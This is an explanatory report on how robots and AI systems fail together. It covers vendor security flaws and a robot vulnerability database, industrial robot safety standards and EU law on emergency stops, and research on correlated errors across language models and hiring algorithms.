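Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of its control app. Anyone connected to the robot's Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, steer it and use its emergency stop without logging in. An intruder with a modified app could join a session without the operator noticing. An intruder on the local network could also disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

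There is a case for letting anyone trigger an emergency stop, as with the Polish railways' radio-stop signal, but it doesn't justify letting anyone steer the robot. The flaw that cuts the operator off is more dangerous than a false stop, because the operator may be unable to stop a robot that someone else is driving. INCIBE knew of no fix when it published its advisory in July 2026.

### What the affected robots had in common

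| Case | Robots tested by the finders | What was shared | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | One | The maker's firmware | February 2026, but probably not for the EDU version |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Two, in one room | The maker's firmware and cloud service | Cloud in July 2026; firmware in September, not checked by the finder |
| Shark vacuums | Two | The maker's cloud permissions | Cloud, July 2026 |
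| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Number not published | The maker's control app | None reported |

In these four cases, the defect was in one maker's product or cloud service. Unitree and SharkNinja used public standards, including DDS, Bluetooth and the messaging standard MQTT, but those standards did not require the mistakes. DDS offers authentication, Bluetooth offers pairing, and Amazon's service can restrict each vacuum to its own channel. The design of DDS is still partly responsible, because it lets a maker leave out authentication and sell a robot that otherwise works.

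Robots that each have their own key can also fail together. Each G1 had its own key, but all owners relied on one cloud service to keep the keys from strangers, so one missing check exposed every key.

### The robot vulnerability database

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 flaws assessed, an attacker could use 897 over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware.

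The database has 255 records specifically about robots:

| Robot records | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

For AI software, 90% of the flaws had a confirmed fix. The true gap between AI software and robots may be smaller, because much AI software is open source and its repairs are public. Robot makers often release updates without explaining them, so they may have fixed some flaws that have no confirmed fix. To match the 90%, however, they would need to have quietly repaired 103 of the 128 robot flaws without a confirmed fix, or about 80%, so some of the gap is probably real.

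The 65.5% figure is a share of the flaws that somebody looked for, found and published, so it does not show that two-thirds of robots are open to strangers. Each flaw counts once, whether it affects ten machines or half a million. Researchers tend to choose robots they can afford, and they may prefer flaws that make a striking demonstration. A company that invites reports and pays for them will have more records than one that threatens or ignores researchers. Unitree opened its official reporting programme in November 2025, so a rise in its records after that would not reliably show that its robots were getting worse.

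The organisers also have an interest in the subject. Researchers from VicOne, a security company, run the group's robot hacking events, according to its profile on CTFtime, a website about hacking competitions. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to treat the group's estimate of physical danger more cautiously than its count of flaws that need no login.

Testing a chosen set of robots avoids part of this bias because robots enter the sample whether or not they have flaws. IOActive (2026) describes a 2017 project in which researchers assessed more than a dozen robots from several makers and found nearly 50 flaws. Weak security was therefore not limited to one company, though these results are now old. Recent research to compare with the database is limited. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most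 dealt with physical safety and fewer covered cybersecurity.

### Whether private protocols are safer

A maker can design its own protocol and keep it secret, hoping attackers will not understand it. Unitree used private encryption, but Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found the same built-in keys in all its units. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. If all robots share a key, someone who takes one apart can obtain the key to all of them. ECOVACS made the same mistake with its robot lawnmowers and vacuums, according to GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key*.

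Secrecy does slow attackers down. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 but two days on the Go2, which used a public protocol for the relevant messages and ran software that other owners had already studied. The DJI case suggests that AI is shortening this delay, since an owner with a coding assistant could work out a private system for fun.

A private protocol also limits a flaw to one brand. Someone with a Shark certificate cannot command a DJI vacuum. By contrast, the mistake in the DDS discovery rules affected several companies' products. But makers can get most of this protection by writing their own implementations of a public protocol. A private protocol does not protect machines of the same brand from a shared flaw, and the largest makers have hundreds of thousands of similar machines.

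Unitree and SharkNinja could repair their cloud services quickly because they controlled the servers and didn't need anyone else's agreement, whereas the railways have to agree on a new radio command. A maker that publishes its protocol can still control its servers and repair them just as quickly.

Publishing software's code does not guarantee that it is secure, as Heartbleed showed. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open platform for robot AI, had a flaw that let attackers run their own programs without logging in. OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) reported in April that no fix was available.

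In these cases, secrecy failed to protect several widely sold robots, and an outside reviewer would have quickly noticed some of the makers' mistakes, such as using one key for every machine. The cases cannot show whether open or private protocols have more flaws on average, because private products that withstood an attack rarely make the news. Most makers would do better to use a public protocol with authentication switched on, a different key in each robot and separate implementations. A public protocol would also let a warehouse with robots from five companies stop them all with one command, which would be much harder with five secret protocols.

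## Robot safety standards and the laws that rely on them

A factory robot can injure someone even when nobody has attacked it, so makers need standards for physical safety as well as for communication. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In Europe, following such a standard also helps a maker show that a machine meets legal requirements, which gives competitors a strong reason to follow the same one.

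### What ISO 10218 requires

RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that Part 1 of the standard is for companies that make robots and Part 2 is for those that install them in a workplace. The United States and Canada adopted earlier editions as their national standards. The national members of CEN, a European standards organisation, must adopt its *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the European version of Part 1, without alteration. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition took nearly eight years and was the first major revision since 2011.

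Much of the standard concerns safety functions, the tasks a control system must perform to protect people. One stops the arm when somebody opens a gate, and another keeps the arm below a set speed. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. Every robot maker had to make changes to meet the new requirements.

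Makers usually keep safety functions separate from the main controller, which plans the robot arm's movements. A safety controller independently checks the position of the joints and cuts power to the motors if the arm moves too fast or too far. The main controller can then run complicated software, including an AI model, without the maker having to prove all of it correct.

The safety controller must be reliable. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, a thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would have up to four such failures a year. The edition also required a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function, which usually means two channels. The design must also score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of measures against common-cause failures, much like the one in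 IEC 61508. IBF Solutions, which sells software for machine safety, notes that the 2025 edition largely drops the blanket requirement and addresses each safety function individually.

According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition adds security requirements only where security affects safety. The standard therefore covers a flaw that lets a stranger raise a robot arm's speed limit, but probably not one that only lets a stranger watch through the arm's camera.

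### Force and speed near people

Most industrial robots work behind fences. Where people and robots share a space, designers can limit either the force of a collision or the chance that one happens.

ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016, limits the force a robot may apply to each part of a person's body. A robot may press on a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but on a face with only 65 newtons. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes requirements for robots that work alongside people and a test for measuring the maximum force of some robots.

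To avoid a collision, the robot must start to brake while the person is still far enough away. In simplified form, the distance is

D = v_h × (t_r + t_b) + v_r × t_r + b + m

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the system's reaction time, t_b is the braking time, b is the distance the robot covers while braking, and m is a margin for sensor error.

A related standard, ISO 13855, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If an arm moves towards someone at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to brake, the required separation is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres, before any safety margin. For someone running at 3 metres per second, it would be 1.8 metres. If the system reacts only at 1.1 metres, the runner will reach the arm while it is still moving at about half its original speed. Every installation that relies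 on the standard walking speed has this weakness, unless its designer allowed for people running.

### Evidence on injuries

Larry Layne of NIOSH counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) found that injury rates fell in American regions where companies installed more robots, possibly because robots took over dangerous work.

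Neither study isolates the effect of ISO 10218. The standard may have helped keep the number of deaths small, but fences, training and rules about switching machines off for maintenance could also explain it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how many hours people spend near robots built to each edition, and accident records rarely include this. Sweden's tractor rule was easier to assess because researchers had yearly figures for deaths, tractors and protective frames.

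### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors at once.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, since only the switch and the brakes have to work. Category 1 can keep an arm on its planned path while it slows down. Category 2 lets work resume quickly, but the machine could move again if its controller fails.

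The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which will replace an older directive in January 2027, makes similar distinctions. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to its motors. A maker may leave the supply on if the work requires it, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

### One stop order for three machines

A warehouse might have one button that sends a stop order to all its automated systems: an AI agent that orders stock and pays suppliers, a robot arm bolted to the floor, and a walking humanoid carrying a 15-kilogram box.

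| | Cut power at once | Stop, then cut power | Stop and keep power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | The program ends, perhaps halfway through a purchase | It completes or cancels the purchase, then ends | It pauses and remembers where it was |
| Fixed arm | The brakes hold it, though some grippers drop their load | It slows down, then the brakes hold it | The motors hold it in position |
| Humanoid with a box | It falls | It puts down the box and kneels, then switches off | It stands and keeps balancing |

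The agent's program is easy to halt, but if it stops after paying for a delivery and before recording the payment, someone may pay again the next day. A database can undo an unfinished transaction in its own records, but it cannot retrieve money that a bank has already sent.

Cutting the power is usually safe for the arm because it has brakes and is bolted down. The humanoid can fall when its power is cut because its motors must constantly correct its balance to keep it upright. If it weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall can release about 600 joules. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass has only about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy at 0.25 metres per second, the usual speed limit when someone programs it from close by.

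A common stop command that cuts power could also make many humanoids fall at once. If a warehouse has 50 humanoids, and each has a 2% chance of landing on someone, cutting power to all of them would lead to one person being hit on average. A false stop signal would therefore probably injure someone, whereas the false stop signals in Poland mostly delayed trains.

### A safe state for each machine

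A common stop command therefore needs to send each machine into a safe state that its maker has defined and tested. For a humanoid, the right state depends on why it has to stop. If someone walks too close, it can stand still and keep balancing. If the operator wants to take it out of service, it can put down anything it is carrying, kneel and switch off.

If the balance controller is faulty, the robot can't rely on either of these. A second controller could lower the robot to the floor, or at least make it fall away from people. But an arm's safety controller only has to cut the power, while a humanoid's has to move the legs. The second controller may therefore need many of the same sensors and much of the same software as the balance controller, and could fail for the same reason.

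A loss of battery power is easier to prepare for. If kneeling takes four seconds and uses 2 kilowatts, a reserve of about 2 watt-hours is enough.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping partway through an action can create new risks. The article advises engineers to withdraw a robot's authorisation at random moments during tests, compare its response with an approved plan, and record how quickly the order reaches the motors. The same kind of test would show whether the purchasing agent leaves payments unrecorded.

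A standard for mixed fleets could specify the stop command, the time allowed and a reply in which each machine reports the state it has reached. Makers would still decide how their machines reach that state. The standard would also have to specify whether the stop command needs authentication, which involves the same trade-off as on the railways.

European law allows this approach. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks" and lets it trigger protective movements such as kneeling. The regulation exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

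### The unfinished standard for robots that balance

The engineering association IEEE (2025) observes that most robot standards assume a machine is fixed in place or stays upright without active control. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, found that three existing standards left out industrial robots that balance. ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 for service robots does not cover industrial sites. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) still excludes the movement of robots on mobile platforms.

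ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early version on which the committee's members comment. Novanta, a supplier involved in the project, says work began in July 2025 and should take three years. On that schedule, the standard would appear in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version, on which work began in January 2026.

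The new standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover homes. It will also leave out robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A second part, on using these robots in a particular installation, will follow.

*ISO/WD 25874*, a page from Albania's standards body, DPS, describes a working draft of safety requirements that would apply to both service and industrial robots. A mistake in these shared requirements could affect homes as well as factories.

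### How the law makes a standard common

The Machinery Regulation states its essential requirements in general terms. For example, a machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not create a hazard. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. These are European standards that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product built to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

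A company that wants to sell a robot in the EU goes through four main steps:

1. It assesses the robot's hazards, including foreseeable misuse, and works out which essential requirements apply.
2. It finds harmonised standards that cover those requirements and follows them, or it develops its own solution and shows that this meets the law.
3. It carries out the assessment that the regulation prescribes for this type of product.
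4. It signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the robot's compliance, and attaches the CE mark.

The third step depends on the product:

| Product | If the maker follows harmonised standards for all relevant requirements | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines not on the regulation's special lists, such as an ordinary robot arm | The maker assesses the product itself | The maker assesses the product itself |
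| Devices that detect people, and logic units for safety functions | The maker may assess the product itself | An outside body must be involved |
| Safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour" | An outside body must be involved | An outside body must be involved |

A company with a better way to detect people must therefore pay for an outside assessment, while competitors that follow the standard can avoid one. This pushes manufacturers towards the same solution and removes an independent check from the products that are most alike.

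The regulation keeps that check for machine learning, but its wording is ambiguous. A model that a company trains and then freezes before sale may not count as "self-evolving". Outside assessors may also miss the same problems as the makers, because both are likely to work from the same standards.

### How a gap reaches every compliant product

If a standard explicitly excludes a hazard, the presumption of conformity does not cover that hazard, and each maker has to find its own solution. This applies to humanoids until ISO 25785-1 is ready. Until then, their makers must meet the general requirements on stability and power failure directly, or come as close as current technology allows.

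A hidden mistake in a harmonised standard is more dangerous because the presumption of conformity does cover it. If the standard assumes people walk more slowly than they do, every company that follows it will build robots that brake too late. The robots will still pass their tests, which use the same speed, and a company that asks a competitor for advice will get the same figure.

The change of law gives standards writers a chance to look for gaps. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reports that the old directive has more than 800 harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, are comparing these with the new regulation, but only where requirements are new or have changed significantly. This makes the job manageable, but if a standard contains an unnoticed mistake about an unchanged requirement, the mistake can pass into the new regulation's list.

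When the committees find a gap in a standard, the Commission can cite the standard with restrictions on the presumption of conformity. In October 2026, it gave examples of possible restrictions for machines that process rubber and plastic between two rollers. These concern protection against software corruption, the reliability of control systems and the risks from moving parts.

ISO 10218 shows how slowly a correction to a standard can gain legal force. CEN published the new edition in March 2025, but the European Commission did not cite it until 7 September 2026. Until then, the Commission cited the 2011 versions, according to the text of the decision reproduced by Certifico. Robot makers could adopt the new security requirements earlier, but only the 2011 versions, which lacked those requirements, gave a presumption of conformity.

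Even this citation was under the old directive, whose list expires on 20 January 2027. To keep the presumption, the standard must be on the new list, which IBF Solutions expected before the end of 2026. If ISO 25785-1 is published in mid-2028 and its citation also takes 18 months, humanoid makers will not have a presumption based on it until about the start of 2030.

### The AI Act and its late standards

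The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also presumes that systems conform to its requirements if they follow harmonised standards. It sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The Act does not define that state for each system, so a standard or the system's maker must do so.

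The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the standards were late. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices |
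| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Machinery has its own row because the amendment removed it from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give consistent protection. The regulation already requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at any time.

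Until the Commission cites AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. The same standard could then be used for both recruitment software and a robot's safety function, which fail in very different ways. A general testing standard might suit both but omit a hazard that only a moving machine creates.

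In July 2026, the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP wrote that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission had requested a group of standards, including those for self-evolving machines, by 20 January 2026. IBF Solutions reports that the standards bodies missed this deadline for some of the group. The annexes to the request, which IBF Solutions published, contain deadlines as late as January 2034.

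When standards are late, each maker has to interpret the law alone. This is expensive for small companies and produces uneven results, but one maker's misreading is less likely to affect every product than a fault in a shared standard.

The delay also benefits companies with existing products. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk AI system before the AI Act's deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The company therefore has a reason to leave an old design alone even when it could improve it.

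In January 2026, machine makers also asked the Commission to postpone the security requirements until December 2027, to match the EU's new security law for digital products (CECIMO, *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation*, 2026). The July amendment did not change the date, and a later paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

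These requirements address flaws like those in Unitree's robots. Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and makers must protect safety-critical software from corruption. Machines must also log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep that record for five years. Authorities can request the log to check compliance, which would help them find machines with a faulty version.

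### Choice, stated results and objections

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company that sees a mistake in one can use a better solution. This safeguard works well for ordinary robot arms, whose makers assess their own products whether or not they follow the standard. It works less well for devices that detect people, because a maker that departs from the standard must pay for an outside assessment. It also helps only if somebody notices the mistake.

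Many standards specify a result and let each maker choose the design, so a fault in one maker's design doesn't necessarily affect other makers' robots. But if a force limit of 140 newtons is too high for some people's hands, every robot built to that limit can hurt them.

EU governments can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw its citation. In 2015, the Commission decided that a clause on the driver's view in EN 474-1, a standard for earth-moving machinery, gave hydraulic excavators no presumption of conformity. Authorities can also act against a machine that complies with the rules but is still dangerous. These powers depend on somebody recognising the problem, often after an accident, and a restriction does not repair machines already in use.

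The European Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable, and no adequate standard is expected soon. A product that follows these specifications is also presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Common specifications can fill a gap sooner, but they still give every manufacturer the same text to follow.

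The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes a Commission plan to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. Under the plan, manufacturers could also use unfinished standards to help show that they comply with the law. Faster work would correct known mistakes in standards sooner. Giving legal weight to unfinished text is riskier, because companies could design products around an error that later reviewers would have caught.

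### The United States and China

The United States has no general presumption of conformity for robots. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. It applies general machine rules and requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards. A voluntary standard such as ANSI R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, can be evidence that the industry knew of a hazard.

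This puts much of the duty on the employer, while a robot's maker may face a lawsuit after an accident. The maker cannot rely on a European-style presumption of conformity, so it has more reason to address hazards the standard misses. But if customers and insurers ask for R15.06, competing robots can still have the same gap.

China plans to make some standards mandatory. A draft plan from August 2026 calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including common interfaces and tests, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026). The government said China had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half of the world's total.

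*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December China's industry ministry announced a week-long consultation on a planned mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoids. The standard would require a single control that switches off a robot's emotional mode. The ministry is also consulting on eight other mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. Makers would have to follow a mandatory standard even if it contained a mistake, so the government would need a quick way to correct it.

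The United States is at an earlier stage with standards for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced a programme run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three aims: to support industry-led standards, to foster open-source protocols for agents, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March 2026 and on a paper about identity by 2 April.

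NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury expects the results could influence procurement requirements and the supervision of financial institutions. If a large buyer accepts only agents that follow a certain standard, developers will find that standard hard to avoid. None of the three aims specifically mentions how to stop an agent or what it should do with unfinished work. Unless the security research covers this, the developer of the warehouse's purchasing agent will have to decide what happens to a half-finished payment.

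## Shared AI models, safety methods and measures

Besides a protocol or safety standard, competing AI products may share a foundation model. Models from different companies often share much of their training data and go through similar safety training. Much of the research on such sharing, known as algorithmic monoculture, concerns software that employers use to rank job applicants.

### When a more accurate ranking leaves both firms worse off

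*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that two firms can both be worse off when they use the same ranking of candidates, even if that ranking picks better candidates for one firm using it alone. This can happen without a bug or a sudden shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. A firm can make its own list or use a shared one that is more accurate. Private lists are independent of each other, but if both firms use the shared list, they rely on the same mistakes.

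Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each list is random, and the probability of a particular order is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. With φ = 2 for the private lists, each puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. With φ = 2.2, the shared list does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire:

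| | Other firm uses its own list | Other firm uses the shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own list | 1.2415 | 1.2271 |
| Firm uses the shared list | 1.2815 | 1.2388 |

The shared list is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 1.2388 on average, less than the 1.2415 it would get if both kept their own lists.

The firm that chooses first gains from the better list, and its average hire improves from 1.43 to 1.48. The firm that chooses second loses slightly more than the first gains, and its average hire falls from 1.05 to 1.00, because it takes the second name on a list its competitor has already used. A private list would have given it a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

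The loss here is small (0.2%) and occurs only if the shared list's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%. They prove that for lists of this kind, some level of accuracy in the shared list always produces a loss, however good the private lists are. Under a different model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm did better by using the same list as its competitor.

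Later work also suggests the average loss is often tolerable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms use the shared ranking strategically instead of simply following it.

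### Rejection by every employer

Even a small average loss can fall on the same people each time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation. They note that 700 companies used hiring software from the same supplier, HireVue, in 2021. If a shared program misjudges an applicant, that person may have nowhere else to apply.

They measure the effect with a ratio:

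H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the systems failed independently)

If two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, 1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual share is 4%, H is 4, because that is four times the share expected from independent mistakes.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared data raises H by training models on credit and census records. In one version, the models for different tasks learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each model learned from a separate random sample of the same population. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because error rates were nearly identical in both versions.

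Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. For photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch had the highest H, above models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. When developers adapted a foundation model, H was higher if they kept it fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top than if they retrained all of it.

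In the census data, H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, for which it was close to 1. An audit that compares only groups could miss a person whom every system rejects.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with 20 language models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. If all had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people and left out the other 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received no interview. Some of these people may have been poor candidates, so their exclusion was not necessarily unfair.

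Monoculture also had a benefit in the simulation. When each firm could hire only one person and all used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the best-ranked people had more offers to choose from. Firms hired the strongest applicants when they used the latest models from several companies. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

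### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models greatly reduced exclusion in the simulation, but many applicants still got no interview because the models tended to rank the same people low. Kim and colleagues also used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
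|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Whatever the cause, a second model used to check the first is likely to repeat its mistake.

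Models used as judges show the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models the same items to classify. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced less than one. The number of independent votes the panel was worth follows from the average correlation between errors, r:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine judges and r = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.5 votes, so adding judges would soon make little difference.

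In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the same formula, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

How often models fail together varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models tested failed on about 5% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. Among 130 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it found none that all 52 models got wrong. Combining models could therefore help a lot in one subject and less in another. Errors in the answer keys can inflate the rate of shared failure, because models that answer those questions correctly are marked wrong.

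### Choosing models that differ

An organisation that wants a second opinion might choose a model from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models of very different sizes from five families. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim, which depends on each model's error rate and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

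P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

With one method of reading models' judgements from their internal activity, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to whether it will catch another model's mistakes.

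How models write may be a better guide to which ones fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to open-ended questions and compressed them in pairs. Texts with similar patterns compress better together, much as a compressed file with two copies of a letter takes little more space than a file with one. Tieman and Markou adjusted for length and the mix of characters, then used what remained as a measure of difference.

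Models that differed more by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten test collections, although the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. The method is useful because it needs no answer key, but most of the shared errors remain. In Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, voting also removed isolated errors more easily than shared ones.

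### What retraining on the same data can fix

A developer could also train several models and try to make them fail separately. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) proved in *Monoculture Robust Learning* when this can work with a single data set. They considered models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and asked how likely all of them are to be wrong about the same person.

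Training a model usually involves some random choices, such as the model's starting values. If one of these choices causes an error about someone, training the model again may correct it. But if the training data includes nobody like that person, every run lacks the same information.

For errors of the random kind, the proof relies on a property called pointwise replicability. With the same random choices, the program must usually give the same answer about a person when it learns from a different sample. If q is the chance that one model is wrong about that person, and ρ is the chance that a different sample changes the answer, then for most samples

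P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of sample, provided q is below one half. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of samples, the chance that five models are all wrong is at most 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If the five models were trained on entirely separate samples, the chance would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

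Only more data helps when information is missing. Suppose a group makes up one person in a thousand and the training data contains a thousand people. The chance that the data includes nobody from the group is about 37%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer needs about 4.6 times as much data, however many models it trains. Cohen and colleagues prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

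Replicable training needs a lot of data, so the paper recommends dividing the data among the models when there are only a few. Each model then learns from less data and may be less accurate alone, but in some settings a joint error is less likely. The proofs don't cover models built on the same foundation model, which the paper leaves for later research.

### One model in many kinds of robot

When many products run on one model, the model's maker can change all of them at once, as CrowdStrike could with its customers' computers. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 warned that a flaw in a widely used model could cause simultaneous failures in critical sectors such as finance and healthcare.

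Google DeepMind is developing models that can each control robots with different bodies. In 2025, it reported that skills Gemini Robotics 1.5 had learned on a two-armed tabletop robot also worked on a humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

These results show that skills can transfer between robots, but they don't measure whether faults do. Some faults probably will. If a model mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, a wheeled robot and a humanoid could both hit it. A mistake in gripping or balancing is more likely to depend on the robot's body. In the image experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, models built on one foundation model did not always fail on the same inputs, which is another reason not to assume that robots sharing a model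 will share all its faults.

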